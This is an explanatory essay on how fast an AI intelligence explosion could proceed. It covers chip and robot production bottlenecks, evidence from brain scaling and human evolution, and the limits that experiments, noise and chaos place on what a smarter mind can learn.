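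There is a limit to how much capacity chipmakers can switch from other products to AI chips. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, already brings in 66% of TSMC's revenue, and smartphones bring in 22%. If revenue is a fair guide to capacity, switching all the smartphone capacity to high-performance computing would increase output in that category by only a third. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from three companies and was perhaps the tightest constraint on production in late 2025.

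Epoch AI expects growth in laboratories' computing power to slow as projects get bigger. A laboratory can rent a few hundred chips within days, but buying tens of thousands takes about six months, and an investment of around $300 billion might require new factories that take four to five years to build. Investors also want to see whether one expansion has paid off before they fund a much larger one. Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in a laboratory's computing power adds about a year to the lead time. On this estimate, a laboratory that was on trend to have a trillion dollars' worth of chips around 2030 would have them around 2035 instead.

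### Robots that build more robots

If robots could do all the physical work, they could build the factories that make more robots and more chips. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* argues that this loop would start later than an intelligence explosion and run more slowly at first, but could eventually become extremely fast.

Forethought expects the first gains to come from using human labour better. AI could give each worker detailed advice, organise firms better and draw office workers into physical jobs. Forethought guesses these changes could together bring a one-off, roughly tenfold increase in physical output. The gain would probably be smaller in chip factories, which already automate much of their work.

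After that, growth would depend on how quickly robots and factories could build more robots and factories. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Forethought uses two rough calculations to estimate how quickly a fully automated economy could double its robots with today's physical technology.

One estimate compares what factories produce with what they cost. American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that output went into new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Forethought thinks that very capable AI managers could make factories two to four times as productive, which would cut the doubling time to a year or less.

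The second calculation starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night and is twice as productive as the average worker would do about six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year, and so pay for itself in five months. But at that pace, its earnings would also have to cover new factories built within weeks. Including this raises the estimate to one or two years, and cheaper AI labour lowers it to about one.

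Forethought estimates roughly a year in its main argument and "a few years" in its more detailed discussion. The longer figure has better support. The numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years for a time, but their makers could draw on a much larger economy for materials and machines. A robot economy that doubled as a whole would also have to double its mines, power stations and machine tools.

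The first calculation also treats all manufacturing as interchangeable. A food factory can't start making lithography machines, however well AI manages it. Forethought acknowledges that equipment that is unusually slow to produce could slow down the rest, and chip factories are an obvious candidate. Epoch AI accepts that robots might speed up construction but calls this very speculative, and doubts that lead times can fall enough to prevent a slowdown.

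Growth could accelerate as robots became cheaper to make. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. Suppose the number of robots first doubles in a year, and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. Successive doublings then take 12 months, 9.5, 7.6, 6 and so on. After 17 doublings, which take nearly five years in total, the doubling time is about a week. If the first doubling takes two years, reaching that pace takes nearly ten years.

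Forethought looks to biology for the eventual top speed. In good conditions, rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit fly populations in days, so things with brains can clearly reproduce that quickly. It is less clear that chips could, because they have to run arbitrary software, which a fly's brain can't do. Flies also feed on complex molecules that other living things have already made, while a chip factory needs extremely pure silicon and thousands of specialised parts.

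### The shortest time to double

The quickest way to increase the world's computing power would be to make better chips in existing factories. Suppose AI designs a chip overnight that is three times as good as today's and can be made on the same machines. The first ones would be ready after about four months of manufacturing and packaging. If total computing power keeps growing 2.6-fold a year during those months, older chips would add about 38% to it. With the new chips, the total would double in just under six months from the start, compared with almost nine months on the current trend. A chip ten times as good would shorten this only to about four and a half months, because most of the time goes into making the first batch.

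Even the threefold improvement is ambitious, since it equals more than two years of progress at the recent rate, some of which came from finer manufacturing processes. The factories would also need enough memory chips, and data centres would need enough power. Faster wafer processing could save a month or two, so four to six months is a reasonable estimate of the shortest first doubling under full automation. Doublings that need new factories would probably take at least a year each until robots had greatly improved factory construction.

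An intelligence explosion that lasted only weeks would therefore have to run almost entirely on existing chips. At the current rate, a month of production adds about 8% to the world's stock. Forethought describes a plausible scenario in which rapid software progress slows after raising effective compute about a thousandfold, and further acceleration has to wait for better chips and more factories.

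A single laboratory could still increase its computing power faster than the world's supply grows. Companies other than the leading AI laboratories use much of the world's AI computing power, and a laboratory with enough money could rent or buy some of it. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the industry's in 2025. In an intelligence explosion lasting weeks, access to other companies' chips could matter far more than the ability to make new ones.

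## What do brains show about how intelligence scales?

A human brain has about three times as many neurons as a gorilla's and is made of much the same parts, yet only humans have built computers. If a modest change in brains produced such a large change in ability, modest improvements to an AI might do the same, and takeoff could be very fast. But much of the gap may come from culture that people have accumulated over thousands of years, and AI models already learn from that culture when they train on human text.

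### An enlarged primate brain

Good neuron counts are fairly recent. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and a colleague developed a method that dissolves brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei, so that researchers can count the nuclei in a small sample and scale up. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, gives an average of 86 billion neurons for the whole brain. About 16 billion of them are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer central to reasoning, language and planning. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) argues that the whole-brain total could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion.

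By these counts, the human brain is a large but otherwise ordinary primate brain. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that its mass is typical for a primate brain with that many neurons, and that a normal proportion of them are in the cortex. It stands out in its total number of neurons, which *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* puts at about three times the number in gorillas and orangutans. Some proportions also differ. The prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, makes up nearly 30% of the neocortex in humans and 17% in chimpanzees, according to figures that *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* takes from the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann.

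Brain size alone is a poor guide to ability across species. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) found that an African elephant's brain is about three times as large as a person's and has 257 billion neurons. But 251 billion of those are in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* reports 6–11 billion neurons in the cortex of whales and elephants, compared with 12–16 billion in humans.

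People have three times as many neurons as apes, which is only about 1.6 doublings, a small step in AI terms. If people also spend twice as long as apes learning before adulthood, the total is 2.6 doublings. Forethought put the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-3 at ten doublings of effective compute. The comparison is loose, since effective compute also counts better methods. Still, either brains gain far more from extra size than language models do, or most of the difference between people and apes has some other cause.

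### Brain size and test scores

Comparing people with each other avoids the differences between species. People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as arithmetic or puzzles with shapes. Psychologists call the common factor behind these correlations general intelligence, or g. It is a statistical summary of how scores vary together, so it need not correspond to any single part of the brain.

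People with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests on average, but larger studies have found weaker correlations. *Genes, Cells and Brain Areas of Intelligence* describes an early meta-analysis of about 1,500 people that found a correlation of 0.33, and a later one of more than 8,000 people, by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues, that found 0.24. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* cites a study by Gideon Nave and colleagues that found 0.19 among 13,608 people in a British health database. Nave's study used a single short test of reasoning, and an unreliable test makes a correlation look weaker than it is.

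*Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann et al., 2022) combined 454 results from more than 26,000 people in many different ways to test how much the correlation between brain volume and IQ depended on the method. Most reasonable choices of method gave a correlation in the mid-0.20s.

At a correlation of 0.2, people whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average score only about 3 points higher on IQ tests (0.2 × the tests' standard deviation of 15). Brain size accounts for only 4% of the variation in scores (0.2 squared).

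One standard deviation is roughly 10% of average brain volume. If each further 10% increase also added 3 IQ points, doubling brain volume would add about 22 points and tripling it about 35. A gain of 35 points would take an average person into the top 1%. That is a big difference among people, but much too small to explain why humans have science and apes do not. The calculation extends the trend far beyond any brain anyone has measured.

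Genetic studies suggest that part of the link between brain size and intelligence is causal, though some of it could come from other factors, such as good nutrition in childhood. Jansen, Nagel and colleagues (2020), in *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes*, estimated a correlation of 0.24 between the genetic influences on brain volume and those on intelligence. *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length* used genetic variants as a natural experiment, because parents pass them on more or less at random. Variants for a larger head in infancy were associated with higher test scores, while variants for greater weight or length at birth were not. Comparing siblings is a stricter test, since they share parents and a home. Small sibling studies found no link, but larger ones have found a correlation of nearly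 0.2 between brain size and intelligence.

People therefore differ greatly in ability despite having nearly the same amount of neural hardware. The 2024 review cites three studies in which the number of neurons in the cortex varied about twofold between individuals, although some of that variation may be measurement error. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, points out that John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, did not need a brain even twice the normal size. His exceptional ability came mostly from how his brain worked. If the same is true of AI, better algorithms could achieve a lot without more chips.

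IQ cannot measure how much more intelligent one mind is than another, because it only ranks people against each other. Someone with an IQ of 150 is not one and a half times as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 100, and the scale has no meaning for a mind outside the human range.

### Yudkowsky's argument from evolution

Yudkowsky's case for a fast takeoff relies on the history of the human line since *Australopithecus*, an ape-like ancestor that walked upright. His argument has four premises:

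1. Natural selection worked in much the same way throughout this period.
2. It produced large gains in intelligence, and the later gains did not take much longer than the earlier ones.
3. Brains became only about four times as large.
4. Intelligent designers can find improvements more easily than natural selection, which has no foresight.

He concludes that improvements to a mind do not become steeply harder to find, at least up to the human level, and that an AI able to redesign itself should therefore improve faster and faster.

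To support the second premise, Yudkowsky estimates that roughly 3.2 million years passed between *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and modern humans. If each step had been ten times as hard as the one before, the second interval should have been far longer. He admits that these species are arbitrary markers and that nobody can say how much intelligence each interval added, but he thinks the growth of brains, tools and language looks at least linear.

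He also reasons from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same thinking with 19%. If extra thinking were of little use, natural selection would favour a smaller brain to save energy. Human ancestors' brains grew instead, so extra thinking must have remained worth the energy it used. Similarly, when lighting becomes cheaper, people can install so many more lights that they spend more on lighting than before.

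The first premise is the most doubtful. Selection for intelligence probably became much stronger as human ancestors came to depend more on it. If so, the last 1.8 million years could have included far more selection for better brains than the 3.2 million before them, and each unit of selection might have achieved less.

Yudkowsky replies with a result from population genetics. A mutation that raises an individual's expected number of offspring by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population. If it does spread, it takes about this many generations:

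2 ln(N) / s

In a population of half a million, a mutation with a 3% reproductive advantage has a 6% chance of spreading to everyone, and takes 875 generations to do so. With a 0.3% advantage, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to 8,750 generations. If the benefits of each improvement had shrunk that much, evolution would have slowed drastically, however strong the selection pressure.

That reply shows that better brains kept leading to more offspring, but not that each mutation kept adding as much intelligence. People compete, so being slightly cleverer than one's rivals may be as valuable among clever people as among dull ones. Yudkowsky accepts that this could have happened to some degree, for instance if everyone preferred the cleverest mates. An AI working on a hard scientific problem gets no such benefit from being slightly better than its competitors.

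Even if all four premises hold, they may not imply acceleration. Natural selection improved brains from outside, but a self-improving AI supplies its own research effort, which grows with its capability. If effort is proportional to capability, the growth equation from earlier gives these results:

| Capability under steady outside effort | Capability when AI does the research |
|---|---|
| Rises with the square root of time | Rises linearly |
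| Rises linearly | Rises exponentially |
| Rises exponentially | Becomes infinite in a finite time |

Yudkowsky describes returns in the evolutionary record as linear or moderately better than linear. Linear returns would give r = 1, and progress would grow exponentially at a constant rate. Anything better than linear would give r above 1 and an explosion. Fossils cannot show which is right, because they preserve skull volume and there is no agreed way to convert that into intelligence. The evolutionary record is fair evidence against very steep diminishing returns, but it cannot establish that progress would keep accelerating.

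### Was evolution selecting for technology?

Paul Christiano explains the sudden rise of humans differently. Fairly simple changes could have made chimpanzees much better at technology, science and passing on culture, but natural selection hardly favoured those changes because chimpanzees live in ways that depend little on such skills, so the immediate benefit was small. Once human ancestors lived in a way that rewarded these skills, the changes spread quickly. AI companies, by contrast, always want more useful systems, so they should make simple improvements as soon as they can, which would make progress smoother.

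In the essay *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo quotes this argument at length and finds it plausible but far from fully convincing. Ngo gives 50% confidence that simple changes could have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and only 30% that people will continually pursue every simple, powerful improvement to AI. Researchers can neglect good ideas for a long time. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about early neural networks in 1969, much of the field gave up on the approach that modern AI uses. Ngo also points out that developers train AI on whatever they can measure, so they may miss important skills, much as natural selection did.

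*Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, a reader's reply to the essay, argues that simple changes must have existed, since humans could hardly have evolved otherwise. In that reader's view, the important question is whether AI developers would overlook such changes.

Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers may be a recent example. It had been less important in language models until OpenAI used it to get from GPT-4o to the much more capable o3. But that gain took 11 months and came in more than one step, so Christiano's view fits this case fairly well. His argument would be weaker for an improvement that is useless until several pieces are in place, because nobody would see partial gains along the way.

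### Culture, children and chimpanzees

Robin Hanson and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich attribute much of humanity's success to culture. A person alone invents very little, but a society can keep useful discoveries and add to them for thousands of years. Henrich's examples include European explorers who starved where local people lived well, because the explorers lacked the locals' inherited knowledge. On this view, the human brain's main advantage over a chimpanzee's is in learning from others, and it is not vastly better at solving problems from scratch.

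In 2007 Herrmann, Call and colleagues, in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested this idea by giving the same problems to 105 children aged 28 to 32 months, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The apes lived in sanctuaries and were 3 to 21 years old, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Cultural intelligence’ gives toddlers advantage over chimps*, and the tests took five hours.

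*The lemur baseline*, a later study that used the same tests, describes the 16 tasks. Ten were about the physical world, such as remembering where a reward was, judging which of two amounts was larger, and using a tool. Six were social, such as learning a solution from a demonstrator, following a pointing gesture, and working out what someone intended to do.

On the physical tasks, the children and chimpanzees both succeeded about 68% of the time, and the orangutans 59%. On the social tasks, the children succeeded about 74% of the time and the apes 33–36%. Herrmann and her colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, and that a general increase in intelligence would not explain the pattern.

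The equal scores on physical tasks are weaker evidence than they seem. Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007) quotes the journal's explanation that the researchers chose an age at which children have about the same physical skills as chimpanzees. Equal scores were therefore likely, and they don't show how far ahead adults would be. Wobber (2014) notes that humans and other apes are much more alike in abilities that emerge in the first months of life than in those that develop later. The social tests may also have favoured the children, because the demonstrators were human.

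The tests may be too easy to measure what matters for science. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* found that ravens, whose brains are much smaller, match great apes on similar tests. But the children's lead on social tasks is large, and learning from others is part of what makes humans different.

Culture can also explain why the change was so sudden. If each generation copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill lasts for an average of ten generations. At 95% it lasts for 20, and at 99% for 100. Ngo cites experiments suggesting that slightly more reliable learners can keep far more knowledge. A small improvement in brains could therefore have produced a large jump in ability once skills survived long enough for people to build on them.

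*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, by the AI researcher Quintin Pope, argues that AI would not get a similar jump, because the jump depended on a peculiarity of the way humans evolved. Nearly everything a person learned was lost when they died, while genes barely changed from one generation to the next. Progress sped up sharply when people began to pass on what they had learned. AI developers have never had to start from nothing, because language models learn from a large share of humanity's written knowledge, and developers can copy everything a model has learned to its next version.

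Yudkowsky doubts that culture explains everything. A chimpanzee that could receive other chimpanzees' knowledge directly would probably still never understand linear algebra, so culture depends on capable brains. He also suggests that humans may have gained only a small part of the possible benefits of sharing knowledge so far, because people take years to teach each other skills that AI systems could copy in moments.

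He acknowledges the counterargument that the first ability to share knowledge might be worth much more than any later improvement. Studies of AI teams partly support this. Naam found that adding agents soon stops helping with harder problems, even though the agents can exchange text instantly. Faster sharing could still shorten a project, but there is no evidence in the human record that it would produce another gain as large as the one from apes to people.

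### Byrnes and the simple core of intelligence

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes uses the brain to argue for a fast takeoff that would not require AI to improve itself. The human cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units. Byrnes believes they all run more or less the same learning algorithm, and that this algorithm is the main source of human intelligence. The algorithm must be fairly simple, since the instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, which contains less than a gigabyte of information. With the same brain design, people learned to farm, write software and build rockets, none of which our ancestors did on the savannah.

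Byrnes thinks today's language models lack this "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and depend on imitating human text. Once researchers find the core and it starts to produce impressive results, he expects superintelligence to take only another 0 to 30 person-years of research. By his account, *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for the same step. He expects the transition to take at most two years and thinks it could happen within a single training run.

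He draws a comparison with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Reaching the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but going far beyond that level took little more. A system that learned mainly by imitation could not surpass humans so easily, because it would run out of human examples to copy.

Very low computing needs are important to this scenario. Byrnes guesses that a human-level system could train on something like one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computation that language models used in 2022. The largest models of that year took a few times 10^24 FLOP, so his guess implies a few times 10^21. That is several hundred times less than the 10^24 FLOP Davidson and co-authors estimated for a human lifetime of learning. If their estimate is closer, a new method could still be much more efficient than today's, but most small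 groups could not afford to develop it.

So far, AI has improved smoothly as compute has grown. Each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, so equal gains in capability require ever larger increases in compute. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2* uses this kind of regularity as evidence against sudden jumps. One commenter replied that the same reasoning would have ruled out humans' rise above other animals.

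Byrnes answers that such trends are specific to a type of algorithm, and that a different type could have a completely different curve, as transformers do compared with the older LSTMs. This is correct, but the example also suggests a more gradual change than he predicts. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, so it took several years and much larger training runs to produce today's models.

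Byrnes argues that the core could be simple even though nobody has found it yet, because a long search does not prove that the answer is complicated. For example, the Riemann hypothesis was still unproved when he wrote in 2025, despite a million-dollar prize, but a proof might turn out to be elegant. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare in technologies with great profit potential. He also expects language models to remain ordinary research tools, no more central to finding a new type of AI than a search engine. If they instead do much of the work of finding it, they will probably be speeding up the rest of AI research too, so progress will already be fast when the new method arrives.

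A simple algorithm can also be slow to perfect. A few pages are enough to explain how a language model works, yet engineers have spent years making such models useful. Byrnes expects the 100,000 or so existing papers on the brain to help researchers with any remaining details, but researchers have not yet built a working theory of the cortex from them. His scenario is possible, and smooth progress with today's methods does not rule it out. But the missing algorithm would have to be simple, need little compute and be quick to refine, and the existence of the brain is good evidence only that the algorithm is simple.

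### What carries over to machines

Several limits on brains do not apply to computers. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, which makes very large brains dangerous for mother and child. Yudkowsky doubts that this was a strict limit, since some people have unusually large heads and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. Food was another limit. Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues suggest that other great apes cannot get enough energy to support many more neurons, and that human ancestors somehow overcame this problem. An AI lab, by contrast, can make a model ten times as large if it can pay for the chips and electricity.

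The fourfold growth of human ancestors' brains therefore doesn't show how far AI developers can enlarge a model. It also doesn't show what a larger model would gain, because evolution enlarged brains and changed their design at the same time, and nobody has separated the two effects. The correlation between brain size and test scores comes closer to measuring the effect of size alone, but it covers a narrow range of sizes in a single species.

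The human brain shows that human-level intelligence is possible on about 20 watts, with a design that fits in the genome. It gives no reason to expect a barrier just above the human level. Human brains may have stopped evolving to be larger for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of building a better mind, such as the extra food a larger brain needs or the risks of childbirth.

The timescale of evolution is the least applicable to AI development. In Yudkowsky's example, a mutation with a 3% advantage needed 875 generations to spread, or about 17,500 years at 20 years per generation. An AI laboratory that finds a 3% improvement can include it in its next training run.

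## How much can a smarter mind achieve without new evidence?

A smarter AI could choose better experiments and learn more from each one, but thinking alone can't supply every fact. Extra intelligence therefore helps much more in some fields than in others. Mathematicians can prove theorems by reasoning alone, but testing whether a drug helps patients survive another five years takes five years.

### Chollet's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

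François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the software library Keras, published *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* in November 2017. He argued that a better brain achieves little by itself:

- All intelligence is specialised. An octopus is good at being an octopus, and a human at being human.
- Minds need the right surroundings. Children who grow up without human contact don't develop normal human abilities.
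- Exceptional intelligence doesn't bring matching power. If it did, people with the highest IQs would solve the hardest problems and take over the world.
- Most human ability lies in shared tools and knowledge. Civilisation has long used these to improve itself, yet progress has been roughly linear.

Yudkowsky answered nine days later in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works.)

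To show that intelligence is always specialised, Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem. It states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. Yudkowsky objected that this average consists mostly of worlds without patterns, where nobody could learn anything. He used coin flips as an example. After M heads and N tails, a formula called Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads on the next flip at:

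(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives the next flip about a 67% chance of heads. A rule that always predicts 73% does slightly better on a coin that lands heads 73% of the time, but worse on most others. Laplace's rule adapts to any biased coin, but it misses a strict alternation of heads and tails, which people soon notice. In a world with patterns, some ways of thinking are more general than others, so the no-free-lunch theorem gives no reason to expect a limit on intelligence near the human level.

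Yudkowsky also pointed out that needing some experience doesn't mean needing a lot. After three days of playing against itself, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero surpassed everything people had learned about the board game Go. This is good evidence against the claim that a single system can't outdo a civilisation. It is weaker evidence about science, because a computer can play millions of real games of Go but can't give a drug to millions of real patients.

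Yudkowsky replied to the point about geniuses that human brains are all nearly the same size and design, so the differences between people don't show what a very different mind could do. People have built rockets, for example, which no chimpanzee has done. He broadly accepted that science had recently progressed at a linear rate and blamed human bureaucracy, but he offered little evidence for this explanation.

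### What very high test scores predict

Researchers can test Chollet's claim about achievement. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth follows Americans who took the SAT, a university entrance exam, by age 13 and scored in the top 1% for their age. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) divides more than 2,300 of them into four groups by score. Over 25 years later, people in the top group were more likely than those in the bottom group to have a doctorate, a patent or a scientific publication. Even the bottom group did much better than the general population.

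Lubinski and Benbow also give results for 563 people in the top 1%, and for two groups with mathematical or verbal scores in the top 1 in 10,000. The table's figure for university tenure comes from a follow-up with Harrison Kell, *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades Later*.

| Achievement | General population | Top 1% | Top 1 in 10,000 (two groups) |
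|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | Under 2% | – | 37% and 44% |
| At least one patent | 1% | 12% | 9% and 15% |
| At least one refereed publication | Under 1% in science | 23% | 39% and 24% |
| Tenure at a major research university | – | 4% | 4% and 8% |

People who scored in the top 1% were about 12 times as likely as the general population to have a patent. The further increase from the top 1% to the top 1 in 10,000, a group a hundred times rarer, was much smaller. This comparison is rough because the groups differed in age and background, and some of the top 1% also belong in the top 1 in 10,000. Still, extra ability keeps helping, though Chollet is right that extreme scores don't bring equally extreme achievement, since at least 85% of the highest scorers had no patent.

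Counting people with patents also hides large differences between them. One member of the highest-scoring groups held 43 patents but counts the same in the table as someone with one minor patent. High scores may also help people get into better universities, but Lubinski and Benbow note that the pattern remains after researchers account for this.

Across the general population, mental ability is weakly linked to creative achievement. Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, report correlations of about 0.16 to 0.21, which would mean that test scores account for 3–4% of the differences in creative achievement between people. The true link is probably stronger, because many of the studies relied on people's own reports of their achievements. Wai and Brown found little support for the idea that ability stops mattering above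 some threshold.

None of these studies can show how much a mind far outside the human range would infer from the same evidence. The people in them also had similar instruments and had to wait as long as everyone else for experiments to finish.

### General relativity from a falling apple

Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* suggests that people learn far less from their observations than they could. In a world where people as smart as Einstein are common, the stars begin to flicker, and the flickers encode pictures from another universe. A new picture of about four million bits arrives every ten years. After three pictures, physicists understand much of the other universe's physics. Yudkowsky concluded that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be seriously considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

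In theory, a mind can learn a lot from little evidence. The answer to a yes-or-no question rules out, on average, at most half of the remaining possibilities, so 20 ideal questions could pick out one hypothesis from a million. A digital photograph contains millions of bits, but most of them are redundant or irrelevant to the question.

*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, by a computational physicist, explains why the apple is a poor source of evidence. Newton's law says that all masses attract each other, but the force between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is only about 3 × 10^−12 newtons. A gentle breeze pushes an apple several billion times as hard. A video of falling apples would therefore show them accelerating downwards but not towards each other, which would also be consistent with the camera being in an accelerating spaceship or the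 ground pulling on everything equally. Henry Cavendish needed special equipment, shielded from air currents, to measure the attraction between two objects in the eighteenth century.

More thinking can't decide between theories that predict the same observations. By Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation under theory A / probability under theory B)

If both theories predict the observation equally well, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. A reasoner can still favour the simpler theory. One reader argued that general relativity might seem about as simple as Newton's theory to a mind with better mathematics, and so could be a serious candidate from the start. That is a fair defence of Yudkowsky, who claimed only that the AI would consider the theory. To find out whether the theory was true, the AI would need other evidence, such as the slight drift in Mercury's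 orbit that astronomers measured with telescopes.

Even in the story, a world full of Einsteins spends ten years with two leading theories, until the first 128 bits of the second picture rule one out.

### Noise and chaos

Random errors also limit what a smarter mind can learn. Averaging independent measurements reduces the error only by a factor of the square root of their number, so a result ten times as precise takes a hundred times as many measurements. A clever researcher may find a less noisy way to measure, but someone still has to build the instrument and use it.

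In chaotic systems, tiny errors grow exponentially. Heninger (2023) calculated that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces, it has grown by a factor of about 244 million (5^12), enough to make an atom-sized error as large as the disks. Measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by only about four bounces. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* adds that quantum uncertainty rules out perfect measurements, so no amount of intelligence can extend such predictions indefinitely.

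These limits matter less for people who can choose what to work on. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that an AI could still outsmart people even though nobody can forecast the weather more than about two weeks ahead. For example, an engineer can build a bridge that stays up in any gust of wind without predicting each one.

### What stays slow

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei suggested asking about the marginal returns to intelligence. Economists use this term for how much more output one extra unit of an input brings. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from hiring more pilots. *Machines of Loving Grace* lists five things that could hold back even a very intelligent AI.

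| Limit | Example | How intelligence could help over time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | Replace some animal tests with tests on cells |
| Missing data | Particle physicists have too few measurements to choose between their theories | Build a larger particle accelerator sooner |
| Complexity | Chaotic systems | Predict slightly further ahead |
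| Human constraints | Laws on clinical trials, people's habits | Design simpler and safer trials |
| Physical laws | The speed of light | Not at all |

Amodei still thinks that returns to intelligence in biology are high. He guesses that powerful AI could make major discoveries at least ten times as fast, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years. His best example is the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which came from a bacterial defence system. Scientists had known about this system since the 1980s, but they took about 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Better thinkers might have seen this much sooner, though overdue discoveries are easy to find in hindsight.

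Amodei is very sceptical that AI could achieve a century of progress in a single year, because some experiments have to be done in sequence. A commenter in a forum discussion of his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* objected that nobody can be sure these bottlenecks can't be shortened or avoided. That is true in the long run, and Amodei also expects AI to find ways around many of them. But the workarounds need testing too, so they would probably arrive too late to help in the first weeks or months of an intelligence explosion.

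### Mathematics, forecasting and medicine

Mathematics has the highest returns to intelligence because finding and checking a proof takes only reasoning, with no new measurements. Two results from 2026 fit this pattern. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). In November, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

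Forecasters have to work with incomplete information. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. About a year earlier, the gap was 20 points.

The tie doesn't show whether AI has reached a limit, but further improvement may be hard to see. One common score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the best possible estimate for an event, given everything anyone could know, is 70%. A perfect forecaster who says 70% gets an average score of 0.21, someone who says 60% gets 0.22, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Perfect judgement scores only slightly better than good judgement because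 most of the error comes from uncertainty that nobody could remove.

In medicine, the returns to intelligence depend on the task. In Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), an AI system correctly diagnosed 83% of simulated versions of very hard cases, compared with 36% for general physicians with reference materials. Diagnosis relies mostly on knowledge doctors have already gained from earlier patients, but a new treatment needs new evidence. Amodei notes that experiments on people often take years, or decades when researchers study long-term effects.

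Better drugs could shorten some trials. Many trials are large because the drugs have small effects, and a drug with half the effect needs about four times as many patients. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 after about nine months, partly because they worked so well. AI could also choose drugs that are more likely to succeed. If the success rate rose from 10% to 50%, the same number of trials would produce five times as many treatments. But each trial would still take as long, unless the drugs had larger effects.

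### Can simulation replace experiments?

An AI could avoid slow experiments if it could simulate them accurately. It would need to know the system's rules and starting conditions, and have enough computing power to apply the rules. AlphaGo Zero had all three for Go, which is why it needed no outside evidence.

Knowing the rules that govern a system isn't always enough to predict its behavior. The equations for the force that holds atomic nuclei together are short, but physicists can't solve them in every case. An exact description of 300 quantum particles with two possible states each can take 2^300 numbers, or about 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Approximations often work well, but researchers need experiments to find out where they fail. In human biology, many of the rules are still unknown.

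DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeded where decades of physical modelling had struggled. It learned from protein shapes that scientists had measured in laboratories, so it saves new experiments by reusing the results of old ones. Similar tools could cut a list of a million possible drugs down to ten, but someone would still have to test those ten on cells, animals and people.

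Simulation is least useful when the outcome depends on what people will choose. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that the data needed to master most jobs don't exist yet. There are many books about negotiation, for example, but few complete records of negotiators at work. Customers may not know what they want until someone offers it, so an AI in an isolated data centre couldn't simulate a market accurately. He compares this to the board game *Twilight Imperium*, where he plans for weeks and his plans fail within minutes of meeting real opponents.

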